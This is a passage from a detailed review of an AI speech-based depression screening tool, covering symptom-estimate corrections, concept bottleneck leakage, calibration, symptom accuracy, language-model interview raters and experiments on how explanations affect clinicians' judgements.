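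Insomnia may also lead to depression, whatever its cause. If so, an arrow should run from sleep to depression, and how long the insomnia lasts would matter more than why it began. thymia's network has no such arrow. It also has no variable for caregiving or for physical causes of poor sleep and tiredness, although 1,215 of the 21,379 people in the development data reported sleep apnoea.

A network with a variable for "other cause of poor sleep" could handle explaining away properly, but its developers would need to know how people with and without depression sleep in each circumstance. The 80% and 95% used here are made up. Isolation is probably more practical because it needs no such figures. It is a reasonable approximation when the outside cause is overwhelming, but a poor one when the cause only makes bad sleep somewhat more likely.

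### Concept bottleneck models

Machine learning researchers have mostly studied corrections of this kind in concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that identifies bird species. One part of the model estimates a list of concepts, such as "striped chest", from a photograph. Another part predicts the species from that list alone. If the model misses the striped chest, a user can mark it as present, and the second part predicts the species again.

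The second part of the model needs a value for every concept, so a clinician who corrects an estimate is in effect entering an observation. The model has no built-in way to leave a concept out of the prediction. In experiments on these models, researchers usually replace a wrong value with the right one. They rarely test the decision in the vignette, where the clinician accepts the value but considers it irrelevant.

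*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's estimates. In joint training, both parts learn together, and training rewards accurate concepts and accurate final predictions at once. This encourages concept estimates that carry extra information.

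*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections on pictures of two types of invented robots that differ in their body parts. The researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, so they knew exactly which concepts mattered. With the right list of concepts, a plain bottleneck model classified 84.5% of robots correctly, and 92.0% after perfect corrections. When the corrections came from a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot raised accuracy to 88.6%, while correcting all the uncertain ones raised it only to 86.0%. This is a reason for clinicians to adjust only the estimates they have good grounds to change.

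Correcting the listed concepts can't add one that is missing. When Skirzyński and colleagues used a list that left out some foot shapes, the model misclassified 23% of the robots with those feet even after they had corrected every listed concept. Suicidal thoughts are also a missing concept, because thymia's system doesn't estimate them.

### How leakage makes a correction misfire

Suppose a depressed person's flat voice raises the chance of a high sleep reading from the usual 25% to 50%, even if they sleep well. The clinician finds that the client sleeps normally and enters this. The tool discards the reading and returns 20%, as before. The clinician is right about sleep, but discarding the reading also removes the evidence of depression that it picked up from the voice. For someone who sleeps well, a high reading now has a likelihood ratio of 2 for depression, so the correct probability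 is 33%.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its estimate has more mutual information with the final label than the true concept does. They score this as

max(0, [I(estimate; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label))

where I is mutual information and H is the total uncertainty about the label. A similar score covers leakage between concepts. Their medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may learn to hide signs of spread inside the tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

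Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models to classify images of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every label right. When they replaced the concept estimates with the true values, one model stayed just as accurate, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second model's training had put much less weight on keeping other information out of its concept estimates.

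Entering a correct answer can lower a model's accuracy even when its estimates were already correct, because the model can store extra information in the decimals. Estimates of 0.71 and 0.94 both mean "yes", but the difference between them can encode something else. Skirzyński and colleagues showed this effect. When software had labelled the concepts automatically, correcting all the uncertain ones lowered a plain bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. They then gave models their own answers, rounded to yes or no, and accuracy fell by a similar amount.

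thymia's design limits this kind of leakage. Its small neural networks got no reward for predicting depression, and sorting their outputs into four bands leaves little room for a code in the decimals. It doesn't stop a flat voice from raising the sleep reading, though, because that link comes from the client's speech.

The symptom estimates also share a great deal of information by design. Appetite has only one small network of its own, which uses the reading task. When Norbury and colleagues left that out and supplied only the word-based predictions, which cover other symptoms, the appetite estimate still reached an AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.697 for the full system. The concentration estimate did slightly better without its own inputs, at 0.719 compared with 0.696. This kind of inference is legitimate, and it doesn't count the evidence twice. But a high appetite estimate is mostly inferred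 from what the client said about other things, and that evidence would stay in the calculation if a clinician isolated appetite.

### The dispute over whether leakage is always harmful

Some newer models are designed to leak information beyond the concepts themselves, because a short list of concepts often isn't enough for accurate predictions. They represent each concept by a long string of numbers calculated from the input. When a user marks a concept as present, the model switches to the concept's "present" string, which is also calculated from the input, so the extra information remains after the correction.

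Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that leakage can backfire on unusual inputs. They added random specks to photographs of birds, animals and faces, and then corrected the concepts. Once every concept was correct, plain bottleneck models were as accurate on the speckled photographs as on the clean ones, because each correction replaces the model's estimate with a fixed value. The leaky models stayed much less accurate on the speckled photographs because information from the damaged image still reached the final prediction and distorted it. A hoarse voice or an unfamiliar microphone might do the same to a leaky speech model, causing errors that the clinician could not fix by correcting symptom estimates.

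The proposed remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed representation plus an input-specific part, and shrinks the input-specific part when the model's prediction of the concept is uncertain. On speckled photographs in one animal task, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than that of an earlier leaky model. It doesn't always recover the accuracy it has on clean photographs, and it may fail when the damage is so bad that the expert can't judge the concept either.

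A year later, the paper's first author defended leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), arguing that incomplete concept lists are normal in practice and that a model without leakage then has to be inaccurate. With 22 concepts for identifying birds, a leaky model reached 73% accuracy and a non-leaky one 48%. The leaky model had 500 extra channels for information outside the concepts, but it estimated the concepts about as well as the non-leaky model and became more accurate when users corrected them. For each species, the two models shared on average 4.3 of their five most important inputs, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points.

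Espinosa Zarlenga calls this *benign leakage*. The extra information must cover what the concepts miss and stay separate from the part that a correction changes. According to the paper, some leaky models do stop responding to corrections when the list of concepts is incomplete. The proposed fix is a training penalty for wrong predictions made when all the concepts are set to their true values. Without this penalty, the same leaky design shared only 2.0 of its five most important inputs with the non-leaky model.

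The two sides disagree partly about what it proves when a model responds well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model that becomes more accurate when users correct it has kept the property that matters, and that complaints that it is "less interpretable" can't be tested without an agreed measure. Parisini and colleagues reply in effect that a bad response proves leakage, but that a model can respond well and still leak, since some leaky models respond better than clean ones. A clinician who has to justify a referral needs more than an accurate probability. If 500 unnamed channels also fed into it, the chart of symptom contributions would be incomplete, and the clinician couldn't discuss the rest with the client.

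The argument from incomplete lists is also weaker for thymia's system than for bird identification. The eight depression symptoms determine the PHQ-8 total exactly, so the list leaves out only one part of the system's definition of depression, the history of diagnosis. The argument would be stronger for a tool trained to predict psychiatrists' diagnoses, which depend on things the questionnaire leaves out, such as past mania. Adding those things as named variables would raise accuracy without hiding anything, but it would require collecting more data.

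### Calibration after an adjustment

thymia fitted its calibration curve to outputs that no clinician had adjusted. After an adjustment the curve still returns a number, but that number is the frequency of depression among people who reached the same raw probability by a different route.

In the earlier example with overlapping sleep and fatigue readings, a model that treats the two readings as independent gives a probability of 58% when both are high, but the correct figure is 46%. It gives 34% instead of 30% when one is high and one is low, and 16% instead of 21% when both are low. A calibration curve through these three points corrects all the errors.

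When a clinician isolates sleep for a client with two high readings, only the fatigue reading is left. The model no longer counts anything twice, so its raw output of 44% is the correct probability given the fatigue reading alone. The curve, interpolated between its points at 34% and 58%, still lowers this to 37% because it corrects for double counting that the adjustment has already removed.

Results in the supplement suggest that this is a practical concern. Before calibration, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies of depression was 0.060 with all the speech evidence, 0.052 with only the reading-task predictions, and 0.091 with only the word-based predictions. Because the error changes with the evidence used, one calibration curve is unlikely to suit every combination. The gap of 0.018 after calibration applies to the full, unadjusted system, and Norbury and colleagues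 report no test of calibration after a do-operation.

A developer could run part of that test without clinicians by isolating sleep for everyone in the test set and fitting a new curve. But the study's definition of depression would be the wrong standard, because the PHQ-8 counts poor sleep whatever its cause. A carer with a past diagnosis and a total of 11, including 3 points for sleep, is above the threshold of 10 and counts as having depression. An adjustment that a psychiatrist would approve of could therefore be counted as an error.

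Isolating sleep for everyone also differs from isolating it only for the clients whom clinicians choose. Among 100 clients who end up at 46% because their clinicians found an outside reason for the bad nights, the number with depression depends on how well those clinicians judge reasons. To measure that number, researchers would have to record real adjustments and then give the same clients diagnostic interviews, with interviewers who don't know the tool's result or the clinician's conclusion.

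## How accurate the symptom estimates are

The calculations so far have used the tool's symptom estimates without checking their accuracy. If the sleep estimate is wrong, a chart can show its contribution exactly and still mislead the clinician. How often this happens depends on how well the tool estimates each symptom, and a tool can predict depression well even when its symptom estimates are poor.

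### Test results for thymia's system

Norbury and colleagues collected recordings from 30,135 people and set aside 2,431 of them for a final test. The system reached an AUC of 0.842 for depression and 0.831 for anxiety in this group. When the team counted every probability above 50% as a positive result, 69% of positive results and 83% of negative results were correct for depression. For anxiety, 71% of positive results and 80% of negative results were correct.

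The figures for negative results make the system look more accurate than it is. About 70% of the test group did not have depression, so a program that declared everyone healthy would be right 70% of the time. The likelihood ratios are more informative. For depression, they are 4.7 for a positive result and 0.46 for a negative one, which imply that the system detects about 60% of people with depression and wrongly flags about 13% of the others. For anxiety, it detects only about half. Norbury and colleagues recommend the system for initial screening, but at this threshold it would miss about two in five people with depression. A lower threshold would catch more of them but produce more false alarms.

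In a clinic where only 10% of people have depression, someone with a positive result would have about a 34% chance of having it. Norbury and colleagues consider their 30% a reasonable approximation for British primary care, citing an estimate that four in ten consultations involve a mental health element. But that element may not be depression, and the team used quotas to recruit enough people with a previous diagnosis.

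Results for the individual symptoms are weaker:

| Depression symptom | AUC | Anxiety symptom | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 0.80 | Nervousness | 0.75 |
| Worthlessness | 0.76 | Uncontrollable worry | 0.75 |
| Anhedonia | 0.74 | Trouble relaxing | 0.74 |
| Low energy | 0.73 | Excessive worry | 0.74 |
| Slowed or restless movement | 0.71 | Dread | 0.72 |
| Sleep | 0.71 | Irritability | 0.71 |
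| Appetite | 0.69 | Restlessness | 0.68 |
| Concentration | 0.67 | | |

If one person sleeps badly and another sleeps well, the tool rates the good sleeper's sleep problems as worse about 29% of the time. It makes the same mistake for concentration a third of the time.

An AUC measures only how well the model ranks people. Norbury and colleagues report calibration for the two conditions but not for the 15 symptoms, so a clinician who sees "poor sleep: 80%" has no evidence that about 80% of such people sleep badly. They also compared the sum of the predicted severities with the actual questionnaire totals. The correlations were 0.55 for depression and 0.51 for anxiety, so the predictions account for about 30% and 26% of the variation in the totals.

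### What the labels leave out

The condition and symptom results differ partly because they cover different groups of people. The symptom results cover almost everyone in the test set, while the depression result leaves out the 39% who did not fit the study's definition. Leaving them out probably makes the task easier. A clinic would still have to assess these people, including those who score high but have never had a diagnosis, whom screening is supposed to find.

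Norbury and colleagues chose this definition because, in their earlier experiments, simple speech models trained on it did better even when tested against a plain questionnaire cut-off. They also checked that the people who remained still covered a wide range of scores.

They then tried three definitions that don't use diagnostic history. The first requires at least five depressive symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or anhedonia, and gave an AUC of 0.852. The second requires any four symptoms and gave 0.829. A similar rule for anxiety gave 0.835. The results therefore don't depend on diagnostic history. Norbury and colleagues also take the 0.829 as evidence that the system works for less typical depression, such as cases with mainly physical symptoms. This is less convincing because anyone who meets the first definition, as they word it, also meets the second.

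All three definitions still rely on the questionnaire. The sleep answer is the label for the sleep estimate and also counts towards the label for depression, so a system that predicts PHQ-8 answers well gets credit for both estimates. If a client plays down their low mood on the questionnaire but sounds flat, a tool that picks this up is marked wrong. Diagnostic interviews by clinicians would provide an independent standard.

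The recordings were also cleaner than a clinic's would be, since a clinic can't exclude clients whose speech is unclear. The team excluded people who rushed through the questionnaires, as well as recordings that the software transcribed with low confidence, about 10% of the processed speech data.

### Differences between groups

Norbury and colleagues compared the condition predictions by age, sex, gender, ethnicity, accent, chronic illness and recording device, and found an AUC of at least 0.80 in every group. The largest gap was between women and men in the anxiety predictions, with an equalized-odds difference of 0.25. This measure compares groups by how often the tool flags people who have the condition and how often it flags people who don't. Here the gap arose among people with anxiety, where the tool's detection rate was roughly 25 percentage points higher for women than for men. If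 this figure uses the same 50% threshold as above, the tool probably detects only about a third of men with anxiety.

The higher rate of anxiety among women in the training data may explain the gap, as Norbury and colleagues suggest. When a condition is more common in one group, accurate probabilities will put a larger share of that group above any fixed threshold. The calibration error for anxiety differed by only 0.017 between the sexes, which fits this explanation, though the tool still misses some men with anxiety.

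The same measure was 0.17 for anxiety between people with British accents and those with American or other accents, and at most 0.06 between white participants and everyone else. The second comparison combines Black, Asian and mixed-race participants, which could hide differences among them. All participants spoke English as their first language.

These comparisons cover only the two condition probabilities, and the study has no fairness results for symptoms. A tool could predict depression equally well in women and men while overestimating worthlessness in one group and sleep problems in the other. Those errors could mislead a clinician who works with symptom contributions.

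### Systems that score interviews

Other teams estimate symptoms from interview transcripts, often by asking a large language model to fill in a rating scale. In an early example, *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2023) found that depression scores from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 were statistically indistinguishable from human raters' scores across 145 assessments. But a test of average scores can't show that each person's score was right, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

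Three studies from 2026 tested AI estimates of individual symptoms. *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues) tested 25 openly available language models on interviews with psychiatric inpatients that followed the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which scores ten symptoms from 0 to 6. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on rating 39 items, mostly psychiatric symptoms, in people with cancer. *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues) trained a neural network to predict PHQ-8 answers from conversations with a virtual interviewer.

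| Study | Sample | Reference standard | Accuracy per symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbury and colleagues | 2,431 test speakers | Self-report | AUC 0.67–0.80 |
| Kebe and colleagues | 541 interviews, 277 inpatients | One trained research assistant per interview | Average error of 0.74 points on a 0–6 scale (best model) |
| Kim and colleagues | 101 patients, 3,931 ratings | The psychiatrist who did the interview | 79–84% exact matches on a 0–3 scale, all items together |
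| Tang and colleagues | 275 interviews, 56 of them for testing | Self-report | 36% (tiredness) to 65% (depressed mood) exact matches on a 0–3 scale |

The Korean results look much better than Tang and colleagues' on a scale of the same length, but the tasks were different. In the Korean study, the psychiatrists asked about the symptoms and marked where each one came up in the recording, and the models received these markers. More than half of the psychiatrists' scores were 0, which also makes exact matches easier.

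*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) criticises studies in which the interview contains the same questions as the rating scale. If the interviewer asks how someone has been sleeping, the reply almost reveals the score. This objection matters less for a tool that helps a clinician score a structured interview, because it is tested on the same kind of interview it will be used for, than for a tool that works from a short recording made before the appointment.

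thymia's system is somewhere in between, since its mood question covers the same two weeks as the questionnaires. Norbury and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. But when they used only the sound and timing of the speech, the AUC for depression was 0.783, the same as with the words alone, so the system isn't just repeating what people say about their mood. Tang and colleagues found almost the opposite. Swapping the audio recordings between participants changed none of their model's predictions, while swapping the transcripts changed more than 80%. They had only 163 interviews for training and used averaged sound measurements, whereas Norbury and colleagues had more than 20,000 speakers for development, so both results may be right for their own data.

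### Errors that a total score hides

In the study by Kebe and colleagues, the best model's errors ranged from 0.50 points for reduced appetite to 0.94 for apparent sadness, which a rater judges partly from the patient's face and posture. The error for reduced sleep was nearly as large, at 0.92, even though the MADRS, unlike the PHQ-8, doesn't combine insomnia and oversleeping in one item. *Fine Tuned LLM Aligns with Clinician Ratings for MADRS Severity* reports similar errors, 0.7 to 1.0 points, for a smaller German model trained on nine of the ten symptoms.

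When Kebe and colleagues added up that model's ten symptom scores, the total was off by 3.8 points out of 60. Ten errors of 0.74 points would add up to 7.4 if they all went in the same direction, so many must have cancelled out. The team considers a total error below 6 points clinically acceptable. That comes to 0.6 points per symptom, and the errors for eight of the ten symptoms were larger. The cancelling doesn't help a clinician who adjusts a single symptom. The study still supports scoring symptoms first, because the same model's error was 5.5 points when it estimated the total directly.

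Average errors also depend on how much the scores vary. Tang and colleagues found the smallest errors for symptoms on which most participants gave similar answers. A low error for appetite could therefore mean that appetite is easy to judge from a conversation, as Kebe and colleagues suggest, or that few patients had lost their appetite.

Kim and colleagues had a psychiatrist review every case in which a model and the interviewer disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant. In 29% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, the transcript was too ambiguous to settle the disagreement. Misapplied severity thresholds were the most common clear error, making up about 43% of the clear errors. In 30 cases a model confused a physical problem with a psychological one, and it rated the symptom too high every time. The carer in the vignette, whose tiredness has an outside cause,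 is a similar case.

False positives also often came from people describing distress that had since passed, according to *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. A clinician can catch these errors by asking when the distress occurred.

Some errors come from how a model weighs symptoms rather than whether it detects them. When five language models screened 555 interviews for mental disorders, the cases of anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that they missed often contained explicit symptoms, but the person was also coping well or had support from others. Functioning is relevant to a diagnosis, so giving it weight isn't always a mistake. But if a model gives only a diagnosis, the clinician can't see how it weighed symptoms against functioning. A tool with separate symptom estimates could leave that judgment to the clinician, provided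 that good functioning doesn't lower the estimates.

In the Korean study, the models tended to make larger errors when their explanations were better structured. This may be because harder cases lead to more elaborate explanations. Even so, clinicians can't rely on a well-structured explanation to decide which estimates to trust.

### Sleep or general distress

People with depression tend to have several symptoms at once, so a tool can estimate sleep fairly well without any information about sleep. In the invented clinic from the earlier sections, 30% of people have depression, and poor sleep affects 80% of them and 30% of the others. Suppose a tool's sleep estimate is high for everyone with depression and low for everyone else. It will be high for 53% of poor sleepers and 11% of good sleepers, which gives an AUC of 0.71 for poor sleep. thymia's sleep estimate has the same AUC. thymia's system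 can't detect depression perfectly, so it doesn't work exactly like this, but the AUC alone doesn't show that the system measures sleep.

If a symptom estimate mostly reflects general distress, its contribution is misleading even when it is calculated correctly. For example, the clinician sees a large bar for sleep and asks how the client is sleeping, when the estimate was based on a flat voice or a remark about feeling hopeless.

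Norbury and colleagues knew of this problem, so they favoured small neural networks that were specific to one symptom and checked that the estimates were about as closely related to one another as the real answers were. Their results still suggest that the estimates have a large shared component. In the reading task everyone reads the same fable, so only voice and timing can provide information. With this task alone, the eight symptoms that have their own reading-based network averaged an AUC of 0.628 in the development data. The other seven, which the system could estimate only through their links to the rest of the network, averaged 0.613.

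The predicted severities also correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with measures of how much health problems disrupted people's lives, not much lower than their correlations with the questionnaire totals. Norbury and colleagues present this as a sign that the estimates are valid, but a measure of general distress would produce the same result.

*Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) found that GPT-4 estimated symptoms more precisely when people mentioned them. People mentioned depressed mood in 96% of cases and anhedonia in 53%, far more often than other symptoms, and GPT-4 relied heavily on these two to infer the rest. GPT-4's sleep score for someone who never mentions sleep is therefore largely a guess based on mood.

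Tang and colleagues built this assumption into their model, which first estimates overall severity and then derives all eight symptom scores from it. If the scores depend only on severity, two people with the same score for low mood must also have the same score for sleep. This design predicted symptoms more accurately than eight separate predictors did, but it makes the scores less useful to a clinician who wants to know how a particular client differs from others with the same severity.

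*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) compared 880 versions of a language-model rater, which differed in choices such as the model, the wording of the request and the answer format. Each version's symptom scores were usually consistent with one another, but across the versions this consistency had almost no relation to accuracy. Lin explains that a model can apply one overall impression to all the symptoms, whether that impression is right or wrong. Only 4% of the versions tracked depression significantly better than PTSD, but the two were so closely correlated in the participants' own answers (0.84) that this group could not provide a strong test of whether the versions could distinguish them.

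A better test would compare people who have the same total on the other symptoms but differ in how they sleep. In the invented clinic, the sleep estimate that only detects depression would have an AUC of 0.5 among people with depression, because it gives them all the same score. Researchers could also check whether the sleep estimate predicts the sleep answer better than the low-mood estimate does. Norbury and colleagues have the data for both tests but don't report either. The most useful cases would be people who sleep badly without being depressed, such as some carers, and people with depression who sleep normally.

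### How far raters agree

Human raters disagree too, which limits how closely any tool can match them. Kim and colleagues had a second psychiatrist score 30 of the interviews. The two sets of ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models came fairly close, at 0.82 to 0.87 against the original psychiatrists' ratings. These figures combine all 39 items, so they don't measure agreement on sleep alone.

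In the inpatient study by Kebe and colleagues, the research assistants had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on each item before they could rate patients alone. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is again perfect. Only one assistant scored each interview, so we don't know whether two would have differed by less than the best model's 0.74 points. The studies of thymia's system and SIGMA had no human raters to compare with.

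Agreement between psychiatrists also depends on how they work. Lin recalls a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and disagreed. Psychiatrists responded by adopting explicit criteria and structured interviews.

Lin found much larger disagreements among language models. In 189 interviews, the choice of model explained 30% of the variation in total scores, while stable differences between the participants explained 10.5%. Even among versions with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed 40% of the time about whether to flag a participant. Relabelling the answer options so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Lin used only open models. The larger ones ranked people better but were no better calibrated.

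Most of the disagreement arose because some versions gave higher scores to everyone. Lin used questionnaire results from 40 local participants to reset each version's threshold, which raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement to 20%. A clinic could do the same, but would have to check again after software updates. Running one of the models in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions. The same client could then get different symptom estimates and contributions without having changed.

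A tool could also leave some symptoms unrated. In a study at the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim, described in idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026), a language model marked symptoms "unassessable" more often than the human raters did, especially when the assessment depended on nonverbal or visual cues. thymia's system gives a probability for all 15 symptoms, including appetite, which it infers mostly from evidence about other symptoms. If the system marked this estimate as inferred, the clinician would know to ask about appetite before adjusting it.

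## Experiments on whether explanations improve clinicians' judgements

The main clinical reason to display each symptom's contribution is to help clinicians decide when to trust the condition probability, since symptom estimates are often wrong. Researchers have tested explanations of AI predictions mostly outside mental health. In most of these experiments, participants could read an explanation but not change the tool's inputs.

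### What an experiment has to compare

Many experiments compare people who see an AI prediction and its explanation with people who get no help. This comparison can't show whether the explanation is useful, because an accurate prediction would raise people's scores by itself. The comparison group needs to see the same prediction without the explanation.

Experiments also need to report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. If an explanation only makes people more willing to follow the AI, it will raise average accuracy when the AI is usually right. But it will also increase automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, and average accuracy won't show this.

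In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored the two cases separately. They asked 623 members of the public to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
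| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map of the photograph | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation therefore added 4.8 points to accuracy when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, average accuracy still rose 2.9 points more than with the prediction alone. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, the explanation would have lowered their average accuracy.

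In a clinic where depression is uncommon, thymia's positive results would be less reliable. An explanation that made clinicians more willing to accept them could easily do harm there, even if it had raised accuracy in an experiment with a more reliable AI.

The heat map marks the parts of the photograph that influenced the prediction, so it is the closest of these formats to a chart of contributions. It changed clinicians' judgements very little, for better or worse.

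### The average gain is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Its comparison of explained predictions with predictions alone covers 7,706 participants, who all did tasks with right and wrong answers. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

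That effect is very small. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the effect would be about 1.4 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant with an explanation would score higher than a randomly chosen participant without one about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

The gain was much larger, 0.52 standard deviations, when Haag compared explained predictions with no help. This comparison covers 4,589 participants and a partly different set of studies, so one gain can't be subtracted from the other. But the larger gain suggests that most of the benefit comes from the prediction rather than the explanation.

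Studies with a higher risk of bias found larger gains from explanations. Haag rated each study's risk by looking at problems such as unclear assignment to groups, participants excluded after the experiment had started, and the lack of an analysis plan written in advance. The gain was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the combined gain fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero. The comparison with no help did not show this pattern, so weak methods seem to have exaggerated the value of explanations in particular.

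The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, the type of explanation that includes symptom contributions. It was 0.07 for explanations that show similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe how the input would have to change for the prediction to change. Only the gain for feature attributions was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance, so Haag's analysis does not show that feature attributions work better than the other two.

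These figures average over correct and incorrect predictions, so they could combine a benefit in one case with a harm in the other, as in the melanoma experiment. Haag also left out studies in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next. Several of the experiments with clinicians have that design.

A simple two-group experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain as small as 0.09. Experiments with clinicians are far smaller, so a finding of "no significant difference" between explained and unexplained predictions doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

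### Whether expertise protects clinicians from wrong predictions

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation. But the 8.1-point difference is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the effect of adding an explanation runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4.

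Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes medical expertise as a "firewall".

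A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that physicians who are right one time in nine have hardly any accuracy to lose, so wrong advice can't lower it much. To deal with the difference in difficulty between the two tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning that they got every photograph wrong when the AI was wrong. But a physician who ignored the AI, and had an 11.5% chance of getting each photograph right, would get two such photographs wrong 78% of the time. The label therefore covers both people who followed the AI and people who found the task difficult.

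Other experiments have found that wrong predictions do mislead clinicians. In one by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, then asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments in written cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patient records. The clinicians had a median of five years in practice, but seeing incorrect AI predictions still made them less accurate. For the conditions that the AI got wrong, they chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions.

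Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 health professionals on breast cancer cases. High confidence scores made them trust the AI more, but also led them to rely on it too much and lowered their accuracy. A condition probability of 90%, shown before any explanation, could have the same effect on a clinician.

### What happened when psychiatric clinicians chose antidepressants

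The most relevant experiment with mental health clinicians is still *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), which recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each clinician chose a drug for 17 invented patients with depression. Five cases had no recommendation, and the other 12 had one presented as a machine-learning model's. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong.

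Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo explanation, which said only that the model used the patient's diagnostic codes. Other explanations listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, much like a chart of contributions. The rest gave prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia, and included reasons to avoid a drug.

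Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The clinicians' average score without any recommendation was 0.357.

| Explanation | Average score with a correct recommendation | With an incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

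The study's best-known result is that incorrect recommendations with a list of features led to significantly lower scores than no recommendation (0.262 against 0.357). But most of that drop also occurred without the list. Adding the list to a recommendation raised scores by 0.003 when the recommendation was correct and lowered them by 0.036 when it was incorrect, and neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that incorrect recommendations mislead psychiatric clinicians, but it is weaker evidence that a list of features makes this worse, and it gives no sign that the list helps.

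The clinicians rated correct recommendations as only slightly more helpful than incorrect ones, at 3.52 and 3.40 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own choices was almost the same in every condition.

The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Always following the recommendation would have scored 0.667, but they averaged 0.356 with the recommendations, the same as without them. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Similarly, the physicians in the skin experiment got their first diagnosis right about a third of the time with AI help, although the AI was right about four times in five.

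An explanation could therefore help by persuading clinicians to accept correct advice, but none of the explanations in the antidepressant experiment did so. Part of the gap may also be reasonable disagreement, since several drugs can suit the same patient and the five experts' opinion only approximates how patients would have done.

Later work has confirmed that wrong predictions can lower clinicians' accuracy, and Haag's analysis fits the finding that explanations add little. The finding that correct AI advice doesn't help has held up less well, since the skin experiment found a large benefit, perhaps because its physicians knew they needed help.

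### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

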